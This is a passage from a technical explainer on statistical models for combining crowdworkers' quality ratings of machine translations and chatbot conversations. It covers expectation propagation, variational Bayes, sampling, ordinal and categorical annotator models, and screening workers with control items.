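Now suppose two workers rate the same translation, one giving it a 1 and the other a 3, and neither rates anything else. A single pass through the scores gives a mean of 1.28 and a variance of 0.41 if the 1 comes first, but 1.19 and 0.35 if the 3 comes first. The exact values are 1.23 and 0.38.

The order matters because each score is approximated based on the scores before it. An older method, assumed-density filtering, stops after one pass, and Minka developed expectation propagation to remove this dependence on order. On the second pass, the program divides out the factor for the earlier score and recomputes it, taking the later one into account. In this example, either order leads to a mean of 1.24 and a variance of 0.40, and by the third pass the mean changes by less than 0.001. Minka says four or five passes are typical.

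### Which way the divergence runs

Matching the mean and variance is the solution to an optimisation problem. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly one distribution serves as a substitute for another. If p is the combined distribution from step 4 and q is its simple replacement, step 5 chooses q to minimise

D(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ) dx

This is the divergence from the combined distribution p to its approximation q. The two directions give different answers. Mathur and colleagues describe the step as minimising the divergence "from the approximate to the true distribution", but Minka's formula puts the combined distribution first, as above. With p first, the divergence heavily penalises a q that has almost no probability where p has some, so q has to be wide enough to cover everything plausible.

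Variational Bayes, the main alternative, reverses the order and minimises D(q ‖ p). This heavily penalises putting probability in q where p has none, so q tends to shrink into a region where p is high. *Variational Message Passing*, a page of the Infer.NET user guide, warns that the method tends to fit a single peak of the posterior and understate the uncertainty around it.

Variational Bayes in its usual form treats the quality and the precision as independent. In the true posterior they are closely related, because a score of 3 suggests a superb translation if the worker is careful and a mediocre one if the worker is careless. For this score, the variational calculation uses a compromise precision of 1.11 as if it were known, which gives a variance of 1 / (1 + 1.11) = 0.47 instead of the correct 0.84.

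Expectation propagation minimises the divergence separately for each factor, not for the whole posterior, so its uncertainty estimates have no general guarantee of accuracy. Infer.NET offers only a fully factorised version, according to *Expectation Propagation*, another page of the guide. This version stores a separate distribution for each unknown and ignores the correlations between them. Suppose ten workers all rate the same ten translations, and each worker's precision is known to be 1. The exact variance of each translation's quality is 0.134, but the factorised calculation gives 0.100 because it misses part of the uncertainty about the common level of the qualities, which only the priors determine. The common level cancels out in the difference between two translations' qualities, and for that difference the calculation overstates the variance, giving 0.200 instead of 0.182.

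### When the calculation does not settle

Expectation propagation can fail to converge, and its estimates may oscillate or diverge. Minka proved that a fixed point exists if every factor is bounded above, but there may be several, and the updates don't always reach one. The proof doesn't directly cover the rating model, because the probability density of a score equal to μ + β grows with the square root of τ, and τ has no upper limit.

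Minka tested expectation propagation on the problem of locating the centre of a cluster of points among unrelated clutter. With only 20 points, the posterior had three separate peaks. The regular algorithm did not converge, and a restricted version found only one of the peaks. Minka advises treating such a failure as a sign that a bell curve is the wrong shape for the posterior, and reconsidering the shape before trying to force the updates to converge.

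Damping is a common remedy for oscillation. The program moves the approximate factor only part of the way from its old value to its new one. With a damping factor of one half, the score of 3 would at first add a precision of 0.09 instead of 0.19, and later passes would add the rest. Damping slows the calculation but does not change its stable solutions.

Another difficulty is that an approximate factor can have a negative variance. If the single worker gives a score of 4 instead of 3, the posterior mean of μ is slightly lower, at 1.43, because error is an even more likely explanation of the score. The posterior variance is 1.18, compared with the prior's 1. The rating has made the analyst less certain about μ, so its approximate factor has a negative precision, 1/1.18 − 1 = −0.15.

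A negative precision like this is valid and usually harmless as long as the precisions add up to a positive number. Even in the two-score example, the factor for the 3 ends with a precision of about −0.03. A problem arises when dividing out another factor leaves a cavity distribution with a negative precision, because its curve rises towards both ends and can't serve as a probability distribution. Programs then skip the update, damp it or prohibit negative precisions. Infer.NET has a switch for the last option, named ForceProper, according to Microsoft's *Class GaussianOp*, the reference page for its normal factor. This setting keeps the calculation going but prevents a surprising score from increasing the uncertainty as it should.

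### TrueSkill and other crowdsourcing models

Before Direct Assessment, WMT used a form of the algorithm called TrueSkill to rank translation systems from 2015 until 2017. Microsoft had developed TrueSkill to match players on Xbox Live, and Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014) adapted it to rank translation systems in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. Each ranking of five translations gave ten comparisons between pairs of systems. TrueSkill describes each system's ability with a mean and a variance. After each comparison, it raises the winner's mean, lowers the loser's, and reduces both variances. The means change more for systems whose ability is more uncertain.

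Winn explains that this is expectation propagation with messages that pass only from older results to newer ones. Xbox Live could not reprocess millions of games every day, so the order of the games influenced its ratings. A translation campaign does not have this constraint, and Sakaguchi and colleagues changed TrueSkill's settings to make the order matter less.

An upset changes TrueSkill's estimates more than an expected result does, whereas in the rating model a surprising score loses influence, to the point that a 4 raises the estimate less than a 3 does. TrueSkill at WMT assumed the same amount of noise in every judgement and had no parameters for workers, so only the systems or chance could account for an upset. In the rating model, the worker can also account for a surprising score.

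*How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers* (Bachrach, Minka and colleagues, 2012) uses expectation propagation to estimate people's abilities, the difficulty of questions and the correct answers at the same time. In its model, the chance that someone knows an answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Each question also has a precision parameter, given a gamma prior, that controls how sharply the question separates strong participants from weak ones. From the responses of 120 people to a 60-question intelligence test, the model inferred 46 of the correct answers. The best participant got 50 right, but the model had no answer key to identify that person. On 369 crowdsourced judgements of search results, the model was right 210 times, barely more than the 206 of a simple majority vote.

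In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2016) added the time workers take for each task to their model. Their program processed 12,190 judgements within seconds on an ordinary laptop. They say that switching to another inference method would be trivial in Infer.NET, since the model description stays the same.

### Other ways to compute the answer

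Expectation-maximisation is the easiest method to program. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn use it for the Bayesian Weighted Average, which treats yes-or-no labels as the numbers 1 and 0. Each worker's precision has a gamma prior with shape a/2 and rate b/2. The program starts from the majority vote and repeats two steps. It first computes the expected precision of every worker j from the current estimates z_i of the true labels:

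v_j = (a + n_j) / (b + Σ (z_i − y_ij)²)

Here y_ij is the label that worker j gave item i, and n_j is the number of items that the worker labelled. Then it recomputes each item as a weighted average:

z_i = (λm + Σ v_j y_ij) / (λ + Σ v_j)

In this formula, m is the mean of all the current estimates, and λ is the precision of the prior centred on it. With a = 4 and b = 2, the formula for v_j is the same as the 2018 model's formula for a worker's precision, except that it has no offset. The program takes 50 lines. It finished within a second on a modest desktop computer for 17 of the 19 datasets that Li, Rubinstein and Cohn tried.

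However, expectation-maximisation finds only the peak of the posterior. It gives no variance for the labels, and it computes each worker's errors as if the current estimates were the truth. It may also stop at a lower peak if it starts in the wrong place, as Li, Rubinstein and Cohn report it did in some cases.

Variational Bayes uses nearly the same updates but adds the uncertainty about each item to the squared errors. Every step improves the same measure of fit, so the method always converges. The table below compares the methods on the worker who rates one translation.

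| Method | Score of 1: estimate | Variance | Score of 3: estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.61 | 0.41 | 1.45 | 0.84 |
| Expectation propagation | 0.61 | 0.41 | 1.45 | 0.84 |
| Variational Bayes | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.58 | 0.47 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 0.71 | none | 1.75 | none |

Expectation propagation is exact here only because there is a single rating. The methods also differ most when each worker gives only one rating. If every worker rates dozens of items, the ratings constrain the precisions well and the methods give more similar estimates.

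Published speed comparisons are old and use other models. Minka found expectation propagation more accurate on the clutter problem than variational Bayes and sampling for the same amount of computation. In *Bayesian Query-Focused Summarization* (2009), a variational method performed about as well as expectation propagation but took roughly 50 percent longer to converge. Microsoft's *Performance improvements in Infer.NET 2.4* reports that a standard example took 0.07 seconds with a variational method and 5.8 seconds with Gibbs sampling, which redraws each unknown in turn.

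Sampling methods produce thousands of random draws from the posterior instead of fitting a simple distribution to it, and the analyst estimates means and variances from the draws. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the usual choice when all the unknowns are continuous, as they are in the 2018 model. It treats the current values of the unknowns as the position of a ball on a frictionless surface that is low where the posterior probability is high. The program gives the ball a random push, uses the slope of the surface to follow its path for a while, and accepts or rejects the point where it ends up.

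With enough draws, the analyst can approximate the exact posterior as closely as they want, including its skewness and the correlations that a factorised approximation drops. The draws also make it easy to compare systems. The analyst averages the qualities of each system's items within each draw, and the share of draws in which system A has the higher average is the probability that it is better on those items.

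Monte Carlo methods take a lot of computing time, and the analyst has to check that the sampler has covered the whole posterior. Winn and Bishop (2005) named both as weaknesses. Current programs help with the check by running several chains of draws from different starting points and warning the user if the chains give different results.

### Infer.NET or a sampler

Infer.NET is a free library for Microsoft's .NET platform. The analyst describes the unknowns, their priors and how the scores arise, and chooses an inference method. The library then generates the source code for the calculation, as *What is Infer.NET?* explains. It includes expectation propagation, variational message passing and Gibbs sampling, so an analyst can run two of them on the same model and compare the results. For a normal factor with unknown precision, the library approximates the integrals using a limited number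 of points. The user can reduce that number to make the calculation faster but less accurate.

Expectation propagation needs separate code to compute messages for each type of factor. *Learning to Pass Expectation Propagation Messages* (Heess, Tarlow and Winn, 2013) describes this as a significant practical barrier, because the code can be difficult to write and may need approximations designed by hand. A sampler only needs a formula for the posterior density, up to a constant, and general-purpose programs such as Stan and PyMC compute the gradient automatically. Changing a few lines of code is then enough to give workers a slope as well as an offset, give each system its own mean, or cap scores at 100.

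A sampler is therefore usually the simpler choice for a finished campaign of the size that Mathur and colleagues analysed. With about a thousand unknowns and some ten thousand ratings, a sampler normally takes minutes, while collecting the ratings can take weeks. Expectation propagation is still attractive when a program has to update its estimates after every few ratings, for example to decide which item to send to the next worker, or when there are millions of ratings. An analyst who uses it for speed can run a sampler once on part of the data to check whether the approximation gives similar means and variances.

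## Fitting the model to stars, yes-or-no labels and ordered scales

The 2018 model suits slider scores, which are fine-grained enough to treat as continuous. Stars, tick boxes and short lists of answers produce only a few distinct values, so the analyst has to change the part of the model that describes how quality determines a score. Extra parameters for each worker can capture more of that worker's habits, but estimating them requires more ratings.

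### Stars for a whole conversation

*Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov and Miller, 2018) compared three search strategies, which are ways of picking one reply from the many that a chatbot's neural network could produce. All three used the same network. Each strategy counts as a system here, and conversations between two people served as a fourth. Workers on Mechanical Turk chatted with a randomly chosen system for at least five or six turns and then gave the whole conversation one to four stars.

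| Quantity | Symbol | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the prior for system i | μ_i | Uniform between 1 and 4 |
| Score of system i | M_i | N(μ_i, 1) |
| Offset of worker j | B_j | N(0, 1) |
| Stars that worker j gives system i | S_ij | N(M_i + B_j, 1) |

This model has no latent quality for individual conversations. Each conversation has only one rating, from the person who took part in it, so we can't tell a bad conversation from a rating error. The variance of 1 in the last line covers both sources of variation. The model instead estimates the quality of each system directly. Each system had about 50 conversations, so its estimate hardly shrinks towards the prior.

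The uniform distribution matters less than it may seem, because each system has its own μ_i and the ratings affect μ_i only through M_i. The first two lines therefore amount to a single prior for M_i with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.32. About 27 percent of this prior lies below 1 or above 4, outside the possible range of an average star rating.

The offsets also shrink toward zero. If the system scores were known, a worker whose ratings averaged one star below them would get an offset of −0.5 after one conversation and −0.83 after five. The 41 workers had about five conversations each, too few to reveal how consistent a worker is. Giving everyone the same precision is therefore sensible, but a worker who assigns stars at random then counts as much as a careful one. Kulikov and Miller limited each worker's influence by allowing them at most six conversations per strategy. The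 offset can also reflect something other than leniency, because a worker who is a dull partner may cause dull conversations.

The fixed variances are harder to defend. Together they imply that the stars for any one system have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The observed standard deviations ranged from 0.71 to 0.98, so the model assumes more noise than the data contain and probably overstates its uncertainty. Estimating one shared error variance from the ratings instead would add a single parameter.

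### Yes-or-no labels

The workers also marked which exchanges in the conversation were good and, separately, which were bad. A normal distribution is a poor description of a label that is either 0 or 1. Kulikov and Miller instead model the probability of a positive label with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at x = 0, 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.27 at x = −1. Their formula is

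P(worker j marks turn k with system i as good) = σ(M_i + B_j + T_k)

The new term, T_k, is a turn effect. It accounts for some points in a conversation being easier than others, such as when the chatbot only has to return a greeting. All three quantities have an N(0, 1) prior.

Kulikov and Miller summarise each system by the posterior mean of σ(M_i), which they describe as an estimate of the share of exchanges with a positive label. Strictly, σ(M_i) is the probability that a worker with zero offset gives a positive label at a turn with zero effect, and it can differ from the observed share.

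Because the logistic function is curved, differences between workers pull the share of positive labels towards 50 percent. Suppose a system has a score of 1 and two workers have offsets of +2 and −2. Leaving turns aside, the probabilities of a positive label are σ(3) = 0.95 and σ(−1) = 0.27. If both workers label equally many exchanges, the expected share of positive labels is 61 percent, compared with σ(1) = 73 percent for a worker with the average offset of zero.

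The other reason is that the offsets and turn effects may not average zero. For one strategy, the raw share of good exchanges was 45 percent and the calibrated share was 28 percent. If the workers and turns varied as the priors assume, the curve alone would lower the share only to about 43 percent. Most of the remaining drop must come from workers and turns whose estimated effects average above zero.

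The labels cannot determine that average, just as ratings cannot determine the overall level of quality in the 2018 model. The priors determine how the common level is divided among systems, workers and turns. With four systems, 41 workers and six turn positions, they would assign more than a third of it to the turns. This division does not affect differences between systems as long as the analyst compares the scores M_i themselves. To report a percentage that is comparable with the raw one, the analyst can average σ(M_i + B_j + T_k) over the same workers and turns for every system.

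This model also has no precision parameter for each worker, so someone who ticks boxes at random has as much influence as everyone else. Nor does it have a term for the conversation. If a conversation goes wrong early, all its exchanges may be bad for the same reason, but the model treats them as independent evidence.

### Ordered scales

A five-point scale has an order, but the steps between its points need not be equal. The psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published the graded-response model for such scales in 1969. *AGORA* uses it in this form:

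P(rating ≥ k) = σ(αθ − β_k)

θ is the latent quality of the item, with the prior N(0, 1). Each rater has a positive discrimination α and a threshold β_k for every point of the scale except the lowest. The probability of a rating of exactly 4 is the probability of at least 4 minus the probability of 5.

The model describes a rater who perceives quality with some error and reports the section of the scale where that impression falls. At a quality of β_k/α, the rater is equally likely to give at least k or less than k. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, write the model as σ(α(θ − β_k)), so their threshold β_k is the quality at which the two are equally likely. Anyone comparing thresholds from two publications should check which form each uses.

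In the next table, two invented raters, Mia and Ned, both have a discrimination of 2. The first four columns of numbers give their switching points, and the last two give the posterior mean of an item's quality after one rating.

| Rater | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | Quality after a 4 | Quality after a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.13 | +0.80 |
| Ned | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +2.5 | +0.91 | +1.57 |

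A 4 from Mia suggests a slightly below-average item, while a 4 from Ned suggests one nearly a standard deviation above average. Ned's 4 is stronger evidence of quality than even Mia's 5. Ned's switching points lie 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.0 above Mia's, so no single offset describes the difference between the two raters.

The thresholds also account for ratings that cluster at the ends of the scale. Mia gives the top score, 5, to 73 percent of items with a quality of 1 and 95 percent of items with a quality of 2, so her ratings barely distinguish good items from excellent ones. The 2018 model instead treats a lenient worker's cluster of top scores as error.

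Discrimination is how sharply ratings respond to quality. With α = 2, the probability that Mia gives at least a 4 rises from 12 percent one unit below the switching point to 88 percent one unit above it. With α = 0.2, it rises only from 45 to 55 percent. Precision is proportional to the square of the discrimination, and a discrimination of 2 corresponds to errors with a standard deviation of 0.91, or a precision of 1.2. In *AGORA*, a rating's approximate weight is α² times a factor that is large near the rater's thresholds and small where the rater gives almost every item the same rating. A rater who always gives a 4 therefore has almost no weight, unlike in the 2018 model.

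The latent scale has no familiar unit, so *AGORA* converts each estimate back to the rating scale by computing the rating each rater would be expected to give and averaging over the raters. For an item with a quality of 0.5, the expected ratings are 4.4 from Mia and 3.0 from Ned, so the reported score is 3.7. When raters judge several aspects of a text, such as coherence and relevance, *AGORA* also estimates how strongly the aspects are correlated and uses ratings of one to help estimate another.

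The model's main weakness is that it needs a lot of data, since a threshold is hard to locate if the rater has seldom used the points on either side. Choi and colleagues, who study language models as raters, give the example of a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. Their fit then has two thresholds for that rater instead of four, so the rater's parameters are not comparable with those of a rater who used the whole scale. Crowdworkers who give only ten ratings each will often leave some points unused. A prior can fill in the missing thresholds, but their values then come from the prior rather than the worker's ratings.

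Sharing the thresholds among all raters avoids the problem. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use such a model, the many-facet Rasch model, on a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. With a single question per item, it becomes

log [ P(rating = k) / P(rating = k − 1) ] = θ − s − τ_k

Each rater has only a severity s, and all raters share the thresholds τ_k. This model would fit Mia and Ned only if each of Ned's thresholds were the same distance above Mia's corresponding threshold. It also gives every rater the same discrimination. Followers of the Rasch tradition do this on purpose. They treat a rater who does not fit as a finding about the rater or the questionnaire, rather than adding parameters to improve the fit.

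An analyst can also use the Rasch model to detect a scale that is not working. In a graded-response model the thresholds are in order by definition, but in a Rasch model τ_5 can turn out lower than τ_4. Then no level of quality makes 4 the most likely rating, and the analyst may do better to merge it with a neighbouring point. For this reason, a question about genocide in the comment collection was reduced from five answers to two. Thresholds can be out of order even when raters agree. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the original questions, the models agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement), but the thresholds for violence were out of order.

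An intermediate version keeps a single discrimination but gives each rater separate thresholds. *VetScore* (2026) applies this version to ratings of how much harm a claim in an answer to a veterinary question could do. It uses the fitted model to combine the ratings and to look for the causes of low agreement.

### Items that are hard to judge

The models so far attribute disagreement to the raters. Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, also allow for difficult items. In their model the rater's impression of an item has the distribution

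N(θ, 1 / (τδ))

where τ is the rater's precision and δ is low for difficult items. On a five-point scale, the rater reports a 4 if the impression falls between 3.5 and 4.5. Suppose the true quality is 4 and the rater's precision is 4. With δ = 1 the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the rater gives a 4 in 68 percent of cases. For a harder item with δ = 0.25 the standard deviation doubles to 1, and the figure falls to 38 percent. A rater who misses on a hard item therefore loses less precision than one who misses on an easy item.

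Only the product τδ affects the ratings, so doubling every rater's precision and halving every δ changes nothing. Lakshminarayanan and Teh fix the prior for δ to set the level of both. They also use the same cut points for every rater because, they explain, separate ones would let the estimated qualities drift away from the rating scale. Their model can represent careless raters but not lenient ones, since it has neither an offset nor personal thresholds. The graded-response model allows the drift and fixes the scale through the prior for θ.

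Estimating difficulty also requires many ratings per item. One of the two datasets has 40,340 ratings of how relevant web pages are to search queries, or about four per page. That is very few for estimating a separate δ for each page, but if all pages for the same query share one δ, there are about 67 ratings per δ. Modelling difficulty improved the estimates on the other dataset but not on this one.

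Difficulty treats disagreement as error around a true value, but sometimes people simply have different opinions. Nguyen, Halpern and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Modeling for Crowdsourcing Partially-Subjective Ratings* (2016), studied 24,132 ratings from 3,241 workers, who watched short videos of phone apps running on different hardware. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they would be with the phone. People tend to agree about a perfectly smooth video or a very jerky one, and to disagree about those in between. The model therefore predicts both the mean and the spread of an item's ratings from its features x, such as the app and the processor speed:

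mean = w·x

standard deviation = exp(v·x)

The weights w and v are estimated from the data, and the exponential function keeps the standard deviation positive. Each worker has some probability of giving a genuine rating. Non-genuine ratings come from a normal distribution centred on 3, whatever the item.

An unusual rating is more suspicious when the item's genuine ratings vary less. Suppose a worker whose ratings are genuine 80 percent of the time gives a 2 to each of two items with a mean of 4, and that false ratings have a standard deviation of 1. If genuine ratings of the first item have a standard deviation of 0.6, the probability that the 2 is genuine is only 4 percent. If genuine ratings of the second have a standard deviation of 1.2, the probability is 58 percent.

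The variance that Nguyen and colleagues estimate measures how much opinions differ, so unlike the posterior variance in the 2018 model, it does not fall towards zero with more ratings. However, their model needs informative features, because two translations with identical features would get identical estimates. These features might include the translation system, sentence length and subject matter. The model also has no offset for each worker, so an honest but strict worker can look unreliable.

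### Categories without an order

Some labels have no order, such as the type of error in a translation. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the usual model for these in 1979. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each label. Each entry is the probability that the rater chooses the column's label when the row's category is the true one.

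Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), print the matrix of a competent player of Phrase Detectives, an online game in which people label noun phrases. When a phrase introduced something new, the player labelled it "new" with probability 0.96. When a phrase described a property, the player labelled it "property" with probability 0.72 and "new" with probability 0.21. If the game's four categories were equally common, this player's "property" labels would be correct 90 percent of the time and their "new" labels only 74 percent, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show.

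Another player called almost everything "new". The rows of that player's matrix are nearly identical, so each label is about equally likely whatever the truth is and barely affects the result. Such a player can still be fairly accurate, because new things are common in the game.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler model, Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation. Each rater reports the true label with some probability, which differs between raters. Otherwise the rater is spamming and draws a label from a personal distribution that does not depend on the item. This works for people who click the first answer or guess. The model can't represent honest mistakes, since it assumes that everyone who tries gets the answer right. A careful but strict rater who gives a 3 whenever the truth is 4 would look like someone who often spams.

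Both models can handle a five-point scale by treating its points as categories, but this discards their order. If an item deserves a 5, neither model treats a 1 as a larger error than a 4.

The Dawid-Skene model ignores the order of the ratings, so it needs many parameters per rater. On a five-point scale, each rater's matrix has 25 entries, of which 20 are free because each row must add up to one. The graded-response model has five parameters per rater (a discrimination and four thresholds), MACE also has five, and the 2018 model has two (an offset and a precision). A worker who rates the 70 translations in a WMT batch supplies 3.5 ratings per parameter for Dawid-Skene, 14 for graded response and MACE, and 35 for the 2018 model. On a slider from 0 to 100, a Dawid-Skene matrix would have 10,100 free entries.

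Hierarchical priors reduce the need for data. The analyst estimates the typical rater and the variation between raters from the whole dataset instead of fixing the prior, and estimates for raters with few labels shrink towards the typical rater. Paun and colleagues warn that this can mislead when the crowd has two distinct groups. In Phrase Detectives, a few skilled players supplied most of the labels and many much weaker players supplied the rest, so a single typical player describes neither group. Half the players had labelled 13 items or fewer, and the data were too sparse to fit the models that give each item its own difficulty.

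### Matching the model to the data

The table below follows a rule of thumb of about ten ratings for each of a worker's free parameters. Hierarchical priors allow somewhat fewer. The table omits difficulty and item-dependent spread because estimating them depends on the number of ratings per item, or per group of similar items.

| Rating format | Ratings per worker | Model | Parameters per worker |
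|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | Fewer than 20 | Offset, with one precision for everyone | 1 |
| Slider | 20 or more | Offset and precision, as in the 2018 model | 2 |
| Stars, one rater per conversation | Fewer than 20 | Star model of Kulikov and Miller | 1 |
| Yes or no | Fewer than 20 | Logistic model with an offset | 1 |
| Yes or no | 20 or more | Graded response with one threshold | 2 |
| Five-point scale | Fewer than 50 | Rasch model with shared thresholds | 1 |
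| Five-point scale | 50 or more | Graded response | 5 |
| Five unordered categories | Fewer than 50 | Dawid-Skene with hierarchical priors | 20, partly shared |
| Five unordered categories | 50 to 200 | MACE, or Dawid-Skene with hierarchical priors | 5, or 20 partly shared |
| Five unordered categories | More than 200 | Dawid-Skene | 20 |

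## Screening workers out or giving them less weight

A model with a separate precision for each worker keeps an unreliable worker's ratings but gives them little weight. The older method is to test workers and discard all ratings from those who fail, which is equivalent to giving each worker a weight of zero or one. Many researchers do neither. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate long generated texts, found that only 6 percent of papers include steps such as attention checks to filter out poor data.

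### The control items of Direct Assessment

In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues pair each of the 30 control items in a batch with one of the 70 system translations. Ten controls are degraded copies, from which software has deleted a run of words (four words from a translation of 9 to 15 words, a fifth of the words from one longer than 20). Ten are human reference translations, and ten are exact repeats. At least 40 other items separate the two members of a pair.

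A careful worker should score a degraded copy below the original and give a repeated item about the same score both times. A human reference should score close to 100, since it is identical to the reference on the screen. Some workers still gave these references low scores, which showed that they were not reading.

For each worker, the formal test from Graham and colleagues compares the score differences between originals and degraded copies with the differences between first and repeated scores. A Wilcoxon rank-sum test ranks all these differences together and checks whether the first set ranks higher than chance would explain. The worker passes if the p-value is below 0.05. Mathur and colleagues describe a slightly different version, which compares the degraded copies directly with their originals. Workers who pass are then tested for a significant difference between their first and repeated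 scores. In the original study, this second test removed nobody who had rated adequacy.

Only 94 of the 319 workers who rated the adequacy of Spanish-to-English translations passed the first test. Because an honest worker can fail it, Graham and colleagues refused payment only for work that was clearly automatic or extremely careless. They therefore paid for 410 of the 543 batches but used only 192. The adequacy ranking was based on 15,360 scores, 37 percent of the 41,000 judgements in the batches they paid for. When they offered $1 or more per batch instead of $0.90, they attracted substantially more workers whose batches they had to pay for but could not use.

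Pass rates remain low. Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, made about 20 percent of each batch control items, and 42 of 225 workers passed in the text-only part of the study. Those who passed still ranked a human translation below all the machine translations. Earlier research suggests that crowdworkers mark down human translations that depart from the wording of the reference. Control items catch workers who overlook damaged sentences, but not this kind of misjudgement.

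### Good workers who fail

Mathur and colleagues checked the test against data from WMT's 2016 campaign. They measured each worker's accuracy as the correlation between the worker's scores and a consensus, the average standardised score of the approved workers. Approved workers were more accurate on average, and the test approved very few inaccurate workers. However, it did not approve about a third of the workers whose correlation was above 0.6. If anything, that share is too low, because the consensus includes the approved workers' own scores, which raises their correlations.

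The test did worst on the Turkish-to-English data. About two thirds of the 256 workers failed, and some who passed may have had a correlation as low as 0.2. As in the original study, most of those who failed were still paid. The organisers refused payment only to workers who had obviously scored at random or given everything the same score.

Mathur and colleagues blame the small number of pairs. A sign test shows why ten are too few. It is simpler than the Wilcoxon test because it only counts the pairs in which the worker scores the original above its degraded copy. Someone who scores at random does so in half the pairs on average, reaching at least 8 out of 10 with probability 56/1024 = 0.055 and at least 9 with probability 11/1024 = 0.011. The pass mark therefore has to be 9. A worker who prefers the original with probability q passes with probability

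10 q⁹ (1 − q) + q¹⁰

The table gives the results for one batch and for workers who complete more.

| How often the worker prefers the original | 10 pairs, pass mark 9 | 20 pairs, pass mark 15 | 40 pairs, pass mark 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.99 | more than 0.99 |

After one batch, the test rejects a quarter of the workers who are right 90 percent of the time. The Wilcoxon test also uses the size of the differences, so it probably rejects somewhat fewer. Graham and colleagues pool all of a worker's batches, but their 319 workers averaged only 1.7 batches each, so most had ten or twenty pairs.

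Short tests with a strict pass mark also exclude good workers in other fields. *CounterCount* (2026), in which workers counted details in pictures, reports that requiring a perfect score would have excluded about a fifth of the excellent workers for one mistake in eight trials.

The scores of a worker who fails a screening test may still be useful. Suppose that deleting words lowers a translation's quality by one unit. The difference between a worker's scores for the original and the shortened version is then normal with mean 1 and variance 2/τ, where τ is the worker's precision. A worker who scores the original higher 90 percent of the time has a precision of 3.3, and one who does so 70 percent of the time has a precision of 0.55. A score from the second worker therefore carries about a sixth as much information as one from the first.

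Suppose 100 workers, half of each kind, rate the same translation, and the analyst has already subtracted their offsets. A plain average of all their scores is as accurate as an average from 29 of the better workers. Excluding those who fail the test on ten pairs and averaging the rest is less accurate, equivalent to only 24 of the better workers. The test removes 13 of the 50 better workers, and the seven or eight weaker ones who pass get full weight. Weighting everyone by precision is equivalent to 58 of the better workers, although estimated precisions would give somewhat less accuracy than known ones.

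The result depends on how the poor workers rate. If the weaker half clicked at random, only about one in a hundred of them would pass the screening, and screening would work much better than a plain average of everyone's ratings.

### Control items without a pass mark

In the model of Mathur and colleagues, control items help estimate each worker's precision. The model constrains degraded copies to have lower latent quality than their originals, and repeated items to have about equal latent quality, so scores that conflict with these constraints must contain errors.

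For example, a worker might give the original a score of −1 and the degraded copy +1. Without the constraint, both scores could be exactly right. With it, the best the model can do is to make the two qualities practically equal, so the squared residuals add up to at least 2. The earlier formula for precision then gives at most

(2 + 2/2) / (1 + ½ × 2) = 1.5

If the worker had put the two in the right order, the limit would be 3. The worker's offset cannot explain the reversal, because it shifts both scores equally. A small reversal barely lowers the limit, which would be 2.97 if the two scores were only 0.2 apart.

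This evidence adds to what can be learned about the worker from their ratings of the 70 ordinary translations, which the pass mark does not use. But the constraint can be wrong. If the deleted words were a mistranslation, the shorter version may be better, and the model will penalise workers who notice this and rate it higher. Mathur and colleagues expected the constraints to improve the estimates of precision, but did not report results without them.

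Thirty control items also take up a lot of each batch. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculated how many a worker should get when the items have known true values, such as the prices of household products. Suppose each worker rates ℓ items, of which k are control items, and the analyst estimates the worker's offset from those k alone. The mean squared error of the other items' estimates is then proportional to

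(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

More control items improve the estimate of each worker's offset but leave fewer ratings for the items of interest. If each worker rates ℓ items in total, the error is smallest when close to √ℓ of them are control items, or about 10 out of 100. Estimating a variance for each worker as well raises the number to roughly √(3ℓ), or 17 out of 100.

A model that also learns workers' offsets from the items they rate in common needs far fewer control items. If there are n items of interest and n workers, and each worker rates ℓ items, the best number of control items per worker is about ℓ/√n, which is 4 out of 100 when n is 560. These results do not carry over exactly to Direct Assessment, whose control items have a known order but no known values, but they suggest that 30 control items are more than a joint model needs.

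A joint model depends more on its assumptions, though. When Liu and colleagues simulated workers with offsets and fitted a model without offsets, the joint method needed almost half of all ratings to be on control items. Even then, it was less accurate than estimating the workers from control items alone.

Known values can also reveal errors that the whole crowd shares, which neither ratings of ordinary items nor degraded copies can show. In the price experiment, all 155 students tended to guess too low.

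### One rating per item

Learning from agreement requires several workers to rate each item, which may not be the best use of the budget. Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2022), in *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, studied this before they built GENIE, a set of public leaderboards where submitted systems are automatically sent to Mechanical Turk workers for scoring. They had three workers judge each of a language model's answers to 360 science questions, and repeated this on three days. From these judgements they drew 500 random samples with three labels on each of a third of the answers, and 500 with one label on every answer. Both kinds of sample had the same number of labels, but the model's average score varied noticeably less across the samples with one label per answer.

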